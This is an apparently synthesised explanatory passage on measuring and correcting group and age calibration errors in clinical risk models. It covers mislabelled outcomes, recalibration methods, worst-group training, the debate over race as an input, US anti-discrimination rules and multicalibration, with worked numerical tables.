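The same problem can arise when a model predicts the right disease but the records are incomplete. Suppose 15% of group B have a disease and doctors diagnose only two thirds of them. The recorded rate is then 10%. An auditor who relies on these records will approve a model that underestimates the group's risk and reject one that is correct.

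| Average prediction for group B | Recorded rate | Apparent error in points | Actual rate | Actual error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 15% | +5 |
| 15% | 10% | −5 | 15% | 0 |

A model trained on records that miss some of a group's diagnoses will learn to underestimate that group's risk. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) simulated an underserved group whose disease doctors recorded less reliably. In one scenario, a model that took the records at face value had a ratio of true cases to predicted cases (O:E) of 1.33 for the underserved group and 1.00 for everyone else. A model trained on perfect records had a ratio of 0.99 for the underserved group. Both models had an AUC of 0.71 in that group, so comparing their AUCs would not have revealed the underestimate.

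Whether a model learns a labelling error that affects one group depends on how easily it can recognise that group. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports experiments on medical images in which researchers relabelled 25% of the ill people in one group as healthy, trained ten models on these labels and ten on the correct ones, and tested all of them on correct labels. When group membership was hard to tell from the images, the models trained on the wrong labels lost little accuracy on the affected group, because they learned what the disease looked like from everybody else. The easier group membership was to tell, the more accuracy they lost on that group.

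Liu and colleagues show that inputs that reveal the group improve calibration, but this applies when the recorded outcomes are right. If doctors miss the disease more often in that group, the same inputs let a model reproduce the mistake. Adding race to a model can therefore make its predictions worse for the people it is meant to help, while making the model look better in an audit that relies on those records.

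Recorded outcomes can also be too high. Obermeyer and colleagues note that crime data partly reflect how closely the police watch particular groups. If police arrest Black people more often than White people for the same behaviour, a score calibrated for arrests will overestimate offending among Black defendants.

Random labelling errors can also make a model seem to underestimate risk. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* cites research that found the most labelling errors in chest X-ray data among the oldest patients. Suppose 10% of a group have a disease and 5% of all labels are wrong, in either direction. The recorded rate is then 14%, because more healthy people are recorded as sick than sick people as healthy. A model that correctly predicted an average risk of 10% would seem to underestimate it by 4 percentage points.

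Auditors can detect these errors only by measuring the outcome another way. *Assessing racial bias in type 2 diabetes risk prediction algorithms* notes that uneven detection could exaggerate or shrink the disparities it reports. It treats this as less of a concern for diabetes because national data on diagnosed and undiagnosed cases showed no clear difference in detection between racial groups. Deaths are another useful check because records miss few of them.

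Errors in the inputs are easier to find than errors in the outcome. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* cites pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin and are not equally accurate for all racial groups. If the device reads too high for patients with darker skin, a model that uses the reading will tend to underestimate their risk. Comparing the model's predictions with recorded deaths for each racial group would show the error.

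### Treatment that prevents the event

Treatment that prevents events can make a correct model seem to overestimate risk, as in the earlier example of patients over 70.

The simulations by Neher and Wolfson show how large the effect can be. In them, treatment cuts a person's risk by 90%, people at higher risk are more likely to receive it, and members of one group receive it more often than others with the same risk. The figures below come from their formulas and are for people whose risk without treatment is 20%.

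| Group | Share treated | Observed event rate | Apparent error of a correct 20% prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated more often | 55% | 10.0% | −10.0 points |
| Treated less often | 20% | 16.4% | −3.6 points |

The model is right for both groups, but an ordinary audit would report that it overestimates risk for both, with a gap of 6.4 points between them.

A model trained on these records learns to predict about 10% for the group that doctors treat more often, and an audit against similar records finds no error. But 10% is the group's risk under current care, and its risk without the drug is 20%. If doctors then give the drug only to people who score above 15%, they will withhold it from this group.

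Which figure is right depends on how the score will be used. A hospital comparing its death rate with other hospitals' needs the risk under usual care, while a doctor deciding on a treatment needs the risk without that treatment. The auditor has to know which risk the score is supposed to predict before choosing the outcome to compare it with.

To check a model against the risk without treatment, Neher and Wolfson estimate each person's untreated outcome. A standard formula for this is

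estimate = m + (1 − D) ÷ (1 − e) × (Y − m)

Here m is a separate model's prediction of a person's risk without treatment, e is their probability of receiving treatment, D is 1 if they received it and 0 if not, and Y is the observed outcome. For treated people, the formula gives m. For untreated people, it corrects m by the difference between Y and m, with extra weight to make up for similar people who received treatment.

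Suppose the true untreated risk is 20% and doctors treat half of these patients, but the separate model wrongly estimates that risk at 10%. The corrected estimate is 0.1 for each treated patient. For untreated patients, it is 1.9 if they had the event and −0.1 if they did not, which averages 0.3 because a fifth of them had it. The average over all patients is 0.2, the true risk. The auditor then uses these estimates instead of the outcomes to calculate the calibration error for each group or age.

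The method depends on having enough untreated people of every kind. If doctors treat 95% of the high-risk patients over 70, each untreated patient's correction counts 20 times, and a few unusual cases can decide the result. Those patients are also likely to be unusual, because doctors may have withheld the drug from people who were too frail to take it. If the records do not mention frailty, the formula will count its effect as an effect of going untreated and overstate the risk the treated patients would have faced without the drug.

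## How is the error corrected for known groups and ages?

Correcting a model for a group means moving its predictions towards the group's observed event rate. That only helps if the recorded outcomes are right. If doctors miss a third of a group's diagnoses, predictions corrected using their records will be too low.

Recalibration adjusts a finished model's output. It needs only each person's predicted risk, outcome, group and age, so it works even on a commercial score with a secret formula. As in an audit, the data should come from people whose data wasn't used to build the model, ideally at the place where doctors will use it. The analyst should also set aside some of these people's data to check the result.

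### Shifting the intercept

The simplest correction adds one number to the log-odds of every prediction in a group:

logit(new prediction) = logit(old prediction) + a

In the running example, group B has an average predicted risk of 10% and an event rate of 15%. The log-odds are −2.197 at 10% and −1.735 at 15%, so a, the difference, is 0.46. Adding 0.46 multiplies everyone's odds by about 1.6. A prediction of 20% becomes 28%, one of 4% becomes 6.2%, and one of 1% becomes 1.6%. Adding five percentage points to every prediction would also give the right average, but it would turn 1% into 6%.

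Correcting only group B would leave the model predicting 1,100 events where 1,000 occur, because nothing would then offset the overestimate for group A. Group A needs its own shift of −0.15.

When predictions vary within a group, the analyst has to fit the equation to individual outcomes instead of comparing averages. The ovarian tumour model ADNEX predicted an average risk of 39.5% where the actual rate was 48.5%. The log-odds of those two averages differ by 0.37, but the fitted intercept was 0.81. Shifting the log-odds hardly changes predictions close to 0 or 100%, so raising the average by nine points takes a shift larger than 0.37.

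An intercept shift is exactly the right correction when a disease has become more common in a group but still produces the same symptoms and test results. It cannot change how the model ranks the group's members.

### Changing the slope

If the predictions for a group are also too extreme or too similar, the analyst can fit a slope as well:

logit(new prediction) = a + b × logit(old prediction)

Suppose a predicted risk of 10% must be raised to 15% in two versions of group B, but in one version the predictions are too extreme, with a slope of 0.7. The intercept a for that version is −0.20.

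| Old prediction | Shift only (a = 0.46, b = 1) | Shift and slope (a = −0.20, b = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.1% | 5.1% |
| 5% | 7.7% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 15% | 15% |
| 20% | 28% | 24% |
| 40% | 51% | 38% |

A shift alone would leave the second group's low-risk members underestimated and raise a 40% prediction that was already slightly too high.

Estimating the slope takes more data than estimating the O:E ratio. In the covid-19 example from Riley and colleagues, it took more than twice as many patients. For most minority groups in a single hospital, the analyst can probably justify a shift but not a separate slope.

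Machine-learning researchers call the two-number version Platt scaling. Beta calibration uses three numbers, with separate slopes for the logarithm of the predicted probability and the logarithm of one minus that probability, so it can adjust low and high predictions differently.

### Partial pooling for small groups

With 2,000 members and 300 events, the 95% interval for group B's shift runs from 0.34 to 0.59. With 100 members and 15 events, it runs from about −0.1 to 1.0. Applying the estimated shift of 0.46 with the smaller sample might overcorrect badly, but ignoring it would probably leave the group's risk underestimated.

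Partial pooling is a compromise between the group's own estimate and the estimate for everybody:

pooled shift = w × (group's own shift) + (1 − w) × (overall shift)

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the standard error of the group's own estimate and τ is the standard deviation of the true shifts across groups. If groups differ a lot, or the group is large, w is close to 1. Every row of the table assumes that τ is 0.3, the overall shift is zero, and 15% of the group have the event.

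| Members of group B | Events | Weight w | Pooled shift | A 10% prediction becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 300 | 0.96 | 0.44 | 14.8% |
| 100 | 15 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 12.5% |
| 20 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 10.8% |

For groups of 100, pooling cuts the typical error of the shift from 0.28 to 0.20, averaged over many groups. But it only partly corrects the predictions for a small group whose true risk is unusual. Here, the predicted risk for a group of 100 with a true risk of 15% would still be about 2.5 percentage points too low.

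This resembles the penalty that caused the underestimation, except that τ reflects how much groups actually differ. Estimating τ requires more than two or three groups, so the method works better with many combinations of race, sex and age band than with race alone.

### Correcting with an age curve

Age needs a curve instead of a single shift:

logit(new prediction) = a + logit(old prediction) + s(age)

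This is the equation that measured the error over age, with s as a spline, now used to remove it. The model that assumed a straight line between age and risk would need these corrections:

| Age | Old prediction | Actual risk | Correction to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.4% | 4% | +0.53 |
| 50 | 4.4% | 4% | −0.10 |
| 60 | 7.8% | 6% | −0.28 |
| 70 | 13.6% | 12% | −0.14 |
| 80 | 22.8% | 25% | +0.12 |

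The error in percentage points is largest at age 80, but the correction is largest at age 40, because 1.6 points changes the odds a lot when the risk is only 2.4%.

The spline is least certain at the oldest ages, where there are few patients and often the most events. Holding the correction constant beyond the last well-covered age is safer than letting the spline keep rising or falling. Otherwise, data from a handful of patients aged 88 could determine the treatment of everyone over 85.

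### What happened when Kelly and Smyth added age

Kelly and Smyth compared standard recalibration with a version that takes age into account. Their method first trains a decision tree to predict the outcome from age alone, which divides people into age bands that must each contain at least a tenth of the recalibration data. It then applies beta calibration separately within each band.

They tested it on the census income network and on a network that predicts whether bank customers will sign up for a savings product after a marketing campaign. The VECE figures are for age.

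| Recalibration | Income: ECE | Income: VECE | Bank: ECE | Bank: VECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.67% | 20.67% | 4.69% | 4.69% |
| Platt scaling | 4.57% | 10.13% | 2.38% | 2.83% |
| Beta calibration | 1.65% | 9.59% | 2.48% | 2.77% |
| Age tree with beta calibration | 1.64% | 2.11% | 2.10% | 0.52% |

On the income data, beta calibration corrected the network's confidence on average but left nearly half of the calibration error across ages. The original network was almost 100% confident about people of every age, although it made far more mistakes for those around 50. Beta calibration uses only the network's confidence, so it could barely distinguish a 50-year-old from a 25-year-old. It lowered everybody's confidence by about the same amount, which left the network overconfident between 35 and 65 and underconfident outside that range. The age tree lowered confidence most at the ages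 where the network made the most mistakes.

In both data sets, the improvement across age did not raise ECE. But on a set of photographs, where the variable was how long people took to label each image, the tree method cut VECE from 1.12% to 0.86% and gave an ECE of 1.18%, against 0.80% for the best standard method. Gains were also tiny for a model that judged restaurant and shop reviews, with review length as the variable, because beta calibration had already brought VECE down to 0.37%. The method is useful when the error depends strongly on the variable, as it did with age.

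The ten age bins behind the VECE are about as coarse as the tree's own bands, so both could miss an error confined to a three- or four-year age range. Bands also make a person's prediction jump on the birthday that moves them into the next band. Versions that vary continuously with age were less reliable than the tree when tested, which is a reason to test an age curve on held-out people before choosing it over bands.

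The tree is an illustration, and the correction handles one variable at a time. The results also concern confidence in the predicted label, so to correct a risk score, an analyst would use the same age bands but recalibrate the predicted risk against observed events.

### Refitting with group, age and their interaction

Correcting by group and by age separately can still miss people at the intersection. In group B, 5% of those under 60 have the event and 25% of those over 60. Suppose the risk in group A is 8.75% at both ages. A logistic regression with one term for group and one for age then gives these predictions:

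| Group | People | Actual risk | Prediction with group and age | Calibration error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, under 60 | 4,000 | 8.75% | 7.0% | +1.8 |
| A, over 60 | 4,000 | 8.75% | 10.5% | −1.8 |
| B, under 60 | 1,000 | 5% | 12.1% | −7.1 |
| B, over 60 | 1,000 | 25% | 17.9% | +7.1 |

The average is now right for A, for B, for the young and for the old. The older members of B are still 7 points short, and a doctor who treats people from 20% upwards would still not treat them. Adding an interaction, which lets the effect of age differ between the groups, removes all four errors. With exact ages, the model has a curve for everyone plus a curve for each group's departure from it:

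logit(p) = other inputs + group term + s(age) + s_group(age)

An analyst can recalibrate a model by fitting a new one whose inputs are the old prediction and terms for group and age. Refitting the whole model also lets blood pressure or smoking count for more in one population than in another, so it can improve the ranking among people of the same group and age. But refitting requires every input for every person, and enough people to estimate all the coefficients again. A hospital with a few thousand records will often do better to recalibrate a model built elsewhere on a million records than to refit it.

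Interactions require a lot of data. With six groups and a four-coefficient spline, the group terms, the shared curve and the groups' departures from it add 29 coefficients to the model. Partial pooling also helps here by shrinking each group's curve towards the shared one. If the developers use a penalty, they should not apply it to the main group terms, or it will pull small groups back towards the majority.

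When many groups overlap, even this becomes unwieldy, and multicalibration takes over the job.

### Training for the worst-off group

Developers can also change what training minimises. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over everybody, so a large group counts for more than a small one. Worst-group training, or GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), instead minimises the worst group's loss, by shifting weight during training to whichever group currently has the highest loss.

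Do, Ranganath and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models*, tried this on 418,968 US men whose prostates had been removed because of cancer. Their neural networks predicted survival from details such as age, tumour stage and income in the patient's area. Race determined the groups during training but was not an input, so a doctor would not need to know it to use the model.

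The ordinary network underestimated the risk of death for Black patients, especially in the quarter of patients with the highest predicted risk, where Black patients survived significantly less time than others. Do and colleagues compared this network with a GroupDRO network and a method that penalises differences between the groups' average predicted hazards. The table gives each group's ICI, where lower is better.

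| Group | Patients | Ordinary training | Penalty | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 328,937 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.439 |
| Black | 55,275 | 0.518 | 0.468 | 0.299 |
| Hispanic | 18,648 | 0.385 | 0.490 | 0.345 |
| Asian | 7,846 | 0.363 | 0.431 | 0.413 |
| Other | 8,262 | 0.379 | 0.441 | 0.293 |
| Everyone | 418,968 | 0.437 | 0.437 | 0.427 |

GroupDRO helped Black patients most, but results worsened slightly for White patients and more for Asian patients. It also ranked Black patients against other patients more accurately, with a concordance of 0.696 instead of 0.678, while overall concordance fell from 0.694 to 0.689. After either kind of fair training, survival no longer differed significantly between racial groups within each risk category.

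The penalty is a strange way to correct calibration error, because it pushes the groups towards the same average predicted hazard although Black patients in the data died sooner. A model that predicted the same average hazard for every group would underestimate Black patients' risk. Training with the penalty also gave a worse ICI than ordinary training for Hispanic, Asian and other patients.

The GroupDRO results also need caution. An ICI above 0.4 would mean that predicted and observed survival differed by more than 40 percentage points on average, making any of these models useless for advising a patient. Something is probably wrong with the absolute predictions or the calculation, so the change between methods is more believable than the ICI values. The patient numbers beside the results also add up to the whole data set, which suggests that the results include the 80% of patients used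 for training.

A more basic limitation of worst-group training is that it works well only when the inputs contain some information about why the groups differ. In the running example, if the inputs contain no information about who belongs to group B, the model has to give everyone the same prediction. Even with perfect predictions, group B has the higher Brier score, because a 15% risk is harder to predict than an 8.75% one. Minimising the worst group's loss therefore raises everyone's prediction to 15%, which overestimates risk for the 8,000 people in group A by 6.25 points. To guard against this, Do and colleagues include the whole population as an extra group, but that would not change the result here because group B's loss would still be the highest.

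Do and colleagues also cite an earlier attempt on the same kind of data. Training models on racially balanced samples did not improve performance for the groups on which the models did badly, and neither did training separate models for each race.

### Should race be an input?

Most of these remedies require the patient's group to be entered into the model or known to its user. Using age this way is uncontroversial, but doctors and researchers disagree about using race.

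The argument for using race is that leaving it out can harm the people the omission is meant to protect. The diabetes score without race, for example, left some Asian patients untested. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues argue more generally that "blinding" an algorithm to race leads to worse treatment in every group, including White patients. They accept that there can be good reasons to leave race out, such as to avoid encouraging the belief that racial differences are biological destiny, but want people to recognise the harm this can do.

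That belief is central to the case against using race in risk models. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, describes race in *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* as a social and political system of categories without a biological basis. Some diseases are more common among people with particular ancestry, but ancestry matches the usual racial categories poorly. A model that adds a number for "Black" treats people with very different ancestors and lives as interchangeable. Grouping people this way can make predictions worse. For example, the kidney tool that counted Indian patients as "other" underestimated their risk by more than the version without race did.

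The best-known case of harm from a group adjustment is the estimate of kidney function. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and until recently the usual US equation raised the result by about 16% if the patient was Black. In the United States, patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant when the estimate falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate would have been 18 without the adjustment got 20.9 with it, and couldn't start building up time until their kidneys got worse. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that the calculation delayed Black patients' access to transplants for years.

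Leaving race out of estimates of diabetes risk harmed some patients by making them look healthier than they were, and adjusting for race did the same in estimates of kidney function. So neither always including race nor always omitting it is a safe rule. Choosing between the two versions of a model requires comparing each one's estimates with a trustworthy measure of the outcome in each group, and the dispute is hardest to settle where no such measure exists. Even a well-calibrated race term is a stopgap. If race stands in for poverty, pollution or poor access to care, recording those factors directly would describe each patient better and would avoid changing the estimate for a patient whose circumstances are different.

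KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026) describes how more and more medical specialties and institutions have been giving up tools that adjust for race. The PREVENT equations for heart disease do not use race, unlike the Pooled Cohort Equations they replaced. A new kidney equation without race came out in 2021, but health systems have adopted it unevenly, according to McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026).

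Twelve health systems around Philadelphia made the change together. AONL, an organisation of nurse leaders, reports in *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms* that 721 patients moved onto or up the kidney transplant list after the systems switched equations. Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024) adds that 63 of them received a kidney in 2023. The coalition also dropped race from a lung function test, a calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean and guidelines on anaemia in pregnancy. These counts are good evidence that the old equation had held people back, but they don't measure how accurate the new one is. Because donor kidneys are scarce, part of these patients' gain probably came from others waiting longer.

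Elsewhere progress has been slower. In New York City, a coalition of health systems, CERCA, removed the race adjustment from one of its three priority tools between 2021 and 2023. DiMe, a digital medicine society, found that five of the eight New York institutions that had chosen to work on lung function tests were still planning the change in 2024. Those that looked at the birth calculator found that staff hardly used it but that race often influenced how they counselled patients anyway, which removing race from the formula does not change. In California, CHCF, a health care foundation, blames the persistence of race-based tools on the division of responsibility among clinicians, software vendors, specialty societies and insurers.

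### What US rules require

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, as the US Department of Health and Human Services restated in a June notice (HHS, 2026). A 2024 regulation applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". The law firm McDermott Will & Emery says it took effect on 1 May 2025, in *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*.

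The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires hospitals and other providers to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, sex, age or another protected characteristic as an input, and then to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. HHS has told providers that the rule does not prescribe particular steps.

Nearly every medical risk model uses age, so the first duty covers most of them. But that duty depends only on a tool's inputs, so a provider could draw up the list without measuring calibration by group. Removing race from a tool does not guarantee compliance, because the general ban still applies if the tool leads to discrimination.

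Two later changes have narrowed the law around this regulation. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck out the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS says it will keep enforcing the protections for race, national origin, age and disability, and the remaining ones for sex. In July 2026, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, the older law against race discrimination in federally funded programmes. Under that standard, a policy could be unlawful because of its effects, whatever its purpose. HHS will now act only on intentional discrimination, although it may still treat statistical disparities as evidence of intent.

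LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, notes that the July change affects only Title VI, and that a 2001 Supreme Court decision had already ended individuals' right to sue over disparate impact under Title VI. The regulation on decision tools therefore still stands, but its force is less certain for race because Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI. A model that underestimates Black patients' risk usually does so without anyone intending it, and it is unclear how far HHS would now pursue such a case.

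### When nobody has recorded the group

Do and colleagues point out that any method that adjusts finished predictions needs the patient's group at the time of prediction, which may not be available. A hospital cannot correct by race, for example, if it does not know the patient's race, but almost every record includes age.

Worst-group training needs group labels only for the patients in the training data. Adding inputs that account for the group's higher risk, such as family history, can nearly calibrate the predictions without any group labels.

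Where the records contain hints about the group, the best prediction is an average over the possibilities:

risk = P(member of A) × risk in A + P(member of B) × risk in B

In the running example, a person about whom there are no hints has a 20% chance of belonging to group B, so their predicted risk is 0.8 × 8.75% + 0.2 × 15%, or 10%. If hints raise that chance to 70%, the prediction becomes 13.1%. Even if these probabilities are correct, the model will still underestimate the risk for members of B by 1.9 points on average if it gives them an average 70% chance of belonging to B. Guessing a patient's race from a surname and address also raises objections that asking does not, so a hospital would need a strong reason to do it.

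A hospital can also treat "not recorded" as a category with its own shift. In the Boston intensive care data, patients of other or unknown race had the largest underestimate of any racial category, at 3 points, and a shift would remove it on average. The shift would become inaccurate if the hospital changed how it records race, because different patients would then be in the category.

Measuring the error is easier than correcting it, because an audit requires knowing the group of only a sample of patients. A hospital could ask 2,000 patients to state their race, compare predicted and observed risks within each group, and check whether there is an error to correct before deciding whether to ask everyone.

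## How is the error corrected for many overlapping groups at once?

A 70-year-old Asian woman belongs to the groups "women", "Asian people" and "people over 60", and to every combination of them. A model may need a different correction for each of these groups, and correcting the predictions for one group changes the average prediction in the others.

### Why separate corrections collide

Suppose a model predicts a risk of 10% for each of 500 women and 500 men. The true risk is 15% for everyone over 60 and 5% for everyone under 60, regardless of sex. Most of the women are over 60 and most of the men are under 60, so 13% of the women and 7% of the men have the event. Correcting the predictions by sex would add 3 points for women and subtract 3 for men. Correcting them by age would add 5 points for people over 60 and subtract 5 for people under 60.

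| Group | People | Actual risk | Corrected for sex | Corrected for age | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women over 60 | 400 | 15% | 13% | 15% | 18% |
| Women under 60 | 100 | 5% | 13% | 5% | 8% |
| Men over 60 | 100 | 15% | 7% | 15% | 12% |
| Men under 60 | 400 | 5% | 7% | 5% | 2% |

Each correction is right for the groups it was meant for, but applying both counts part of the same error twice. The average prediction for women becomes 16%, 3 points too high. The age correction alone would have been enough here, but an analyst with two separate audits can't know that.

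Making the corrections in turn works better. After correcting for sex, the analyst measures the error by age again, and it has fallen from 5 points to 3.2. Correcting for age then leaves an error of 1.9 points by sex, and correcting for sex again leaves 1.2 by age. The remaining error shrinks by 40% each time, and the predictions approach 15% and 5%.

A regression with terms for sex and age would reach the same answer in one step, but regression becomes unwieldy with hundreds of combinations of race, sex, age and income. Researchers have therefore developed a general algorithm that corrects the groups one after another.

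### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defined two targets for a collection of groups, which may overlap. The weaker one, now usually called multiaccuracy, requires the average prediction in every group to be right to within a tolerance α:

|average of (Y − p) in group g| ≤ α, for every group g

The stronger one, multicalibration, applies the same limit to the members of each group who received the same prediction:

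|average of (Y − p) among members of g with prediction r| ≤ α, for every group g and every value r

Their formal definition lets a share α of each group break the second rule, because some predicted values have too few people to check.

A model can meet the first target and miss the second. Suppose half of a group has a predicted risk of 5% and an actual risk of 10%, while the other half has a predicted risk of 25% and an actual risk of 20%. The average predicted risk and the average actual risk are both 15%, so the model is multiaccurate for this group, but it underestimates risk for the first half.

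No imperfect model can be calibrated for every conceivable group. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) point out in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that one could always define a group as the people for whom the model was wrong. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore calibrate only for groups that a simple rule can pick out from the data, such as a combination of four characteristics or a small decision tree.

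### The algorithm

Like other recalibration methods, the algorithm adjusts only a finished model's predictions. It repeats a search and a shift:

1. List the groups and divide the scale of predicted risk into bins. A cell consists of the members of one group whose predictions fall in one bin.
2. Look for a cell that has enough people and a calibration error larger than the tolerance, in either direction.
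3. Add that error to the prediction of everyone in the cell, keeping all predictions between 0 and 100%.
4. Sort people into bins again, because some predictions have changed, and return to step 2. Stop when no such cell remains.

For multiaccuracy, the analyst leaves out the bins and treats each group as one cell.

In the running example, a model predicts 10% for all 10,000 people. Suppose the list of groups contains group A, group B and the two age halves of B, the tolerance is 1 percentage point, and a cell must have at least 500 people. Because everyone has the same prediction, each group is a single cell.

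| Step | Cell | People | Prediction before | Observed rate | Shift in points | Fall in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 2,000 | 10% | 15% | +5 | 0.000500 |
| 2 | A | 8,000 | 10% | 8.75% | −1.25 | 0.000125 |
| 3 | B, under 60 | 1,000 | 15% | 5% | −10 | 0.001000 |
| 4 | B, over 60 | 1,000 | 15% | 25% | +10 | 0.001000 |

The older members of B now have a predicted risk of 25%, so a doctor who treats anyone with a risk of 20% or more would treat them. Starting with B over 60, the cell where a shift lowers the Brier score most, would have given the same predictions in three steps.

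The analyst also has to save the list of shifts. Each shift applies to people whose prediction lies in a particular bin after all the earlier shifts, so a new patient's group is not enough to determine their correction. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) therefore saves the corrections and applies them to new people one at a time, in the original order.

### Why the algorithm stops

Correcting one group can disturb another, so it is not obvious that the process ever ends. The proof follows the Brier score, the average squared difference between outcome and prediction. If a cell has an average error of e, adding e to every prediction in it changes the cell's average squared difference as follows:

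average of (Y − p − e)² = average of (Y − p)² − 2e × average of (Y − p) + e² = average of (Y − p)² − e²

The last step works because the average of Y − p in the cell is e. Over the whole population, the Brier score therefore falls by

(cell's share of the population) × e²

A shift may raise the error in some overlapping group, but it always lowers the total. Every shifted cell has at least the minimum share of the population and an error above the tolerance, so every shift lowers the Brier score by at least a fixed amount. The score can't fall below zero, so

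number of shifts ≤ starting Brier score ÷ (minimum share × tolerance²)

In the running example this limit is 0.09 ÷ (0.05 × 0.01²), or 18,000 shifts. Four were enough because the errors they corrected were much larger than the tolerance and little improvement was possible after them. They lowered the Brier score from 0.0900 to 0.0874, which is the score of the true risks.

The limit does not depend on the number of groups, but finding a bad cell takes longer when there are more of them. With ten bins and the 1,160 groups from the earlier example of ten yes-or-no characteristics, the algorithm may have to check 11,600 cells in each round. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a learning algorithm can replace this check if it can predict the model's errors from people's characteristics. Feng and colleagues use the same kind of search to test for an affected group, but without the correction.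 Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that, for an arbitrary collection of groups, finding the bad cells is as hard as a learning problem that researchers believe has no fast general solution.

By the same argument, these corrections need not make a model less accurate overall. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes that they do make it more complex, since the result consists of the original model plus all the shifts. Some versions finish by giving everyone in a bin the same prediction, which can slightly reduce accuracy.

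### A million patients in Israel

Barda and colleagues ran the most substantial medical test, using records from Clalit, a large Israeli health organisation, to evaluate the Pooled Cohort Equations and the FRAX fracture tool. Both models come from other countries, so the researchers first adjusted each one to make its predictions right on average for the local population.

They then applied an adapted version of the Hébert-Johnson algorithm to hundreds of groups defined by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. Their main measure was the ratio between observed and predicted risk in each group, with 1 as the target. The ratios and AUC changes below come from an earlier version of the study, *Addressing Fairness in Prediction Models by Improving Subpopulation Calibration* (2019). The fall in variance comes from the 2021 paper.

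| | Pooled Cohort Equations | FRAX |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,021,041 | 1,116,324 |
| Ages | 40–79 | 50–90 |
| Ratio for everyone, before | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Middle 60% of groups, before | 0.81 to 1.49 | 0.87 to 1.25 |
| Middle 60% of groups, after | 0.97 to 1.07 | 0.95 to 1.03 |
| Fall in the variance of the ratio across groups | 98.8% | 94.3% |
| Change in AUC | +0.12% | +0.31% |

Before the correction, a fifth of the groups fell below each of these ranges and a fifth fell above. The 2019 version does not state whether the ratio is observed over predicted risk or the reverse. Either way, at least a fifth of the groups had at least 23% more heart attacks and strokes than the equations predicted, and at least a fifth had at least 15% more fractures than FRAX predicted. If the ratio is observed over predicted, a fifth of the groups had at least 49% more heart attacks and strokes than predicted.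 If the average prediction in such a group were 4%, the actual risk would be about 6%, which is above the 5% threshold for recommending a statin.

The AUC hardly changed because the shifts move whole groups up or down and leave the ranking within each group largely as it was.

*Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) reports that the algorithm learned its corrections from 70% of the patients, that Barda and colleagues measured the results on the other 30%, and that each group had to have at least 5,000 people. These details make the result more convincing. The minimum group size is a good safeguard against chance, but it means that the study has no results for smaller minorities. All the patients came from the same organisation, so the test could not show whether the corrections would work elsewhere.

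Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, trained models on real patient data, corrected them for combinations of characteristics such as age, gender and socioeconomic status, and tested them on populations that differed from the original one. One experiment changed the place and period, and the other simulated the effects of migration. On average, the correction cut the mean error across groups by 71.8% and the variance by 70.7%. Barda and colleagues had found a larger cut in variance, 94% to 99%, within one population. The two studies used different models, so they aren't directly comparable, but the correction probably loses some of its effect when a group's risk changes between places.

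The algorithm can also use published event rates when individual outcomes are unavailable. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* describes how researchers used it early in the pandemic to adjust a baseline model to the death rates reported for each age group and sex. They had planned to adjust for other illnesses too, but dropped this because they doubted the quality of the published data.

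### When the model is already well trained

Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times to find out when they help. They used five data sets of ordinary records, such as incomes, mortgage applications and medical spending, plus two of images and two of text. For each, they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as Black women or married people over 60. They compared ordinary training with standard recalibration and two multicalibration algorithms, the original and a newer one that sets two learning procedures against each other.

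Isotonic regression, a standard recalibration method, replaces each prediction with an observed rate from people with similar predictions and never gives a higher old prediction a lower new one. It does not use group membership.

The table gives the error in the worst-calibrated group for the medical spending data. The measure is a version of ECE that uses smoothing instead of bins, and lower is better.

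| Model | Ordinary training | Isotonic regression | Original multicalibration | Newer multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.101 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.104 | 0.090 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.155 |

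The first three models are usually well calibrated after ordinary training, and multicalibration did not improve them by a statistically significant amount. This agrees with the proof by Liu and colleagues that a model close to the best possible loss is also close to calibrated by group. The last three models are usually poorly calibrated, and multicalibration improved them greatly. Isotonic regression also achieved most of the gain for naive Bayes, a simple method that treats every input as independent.

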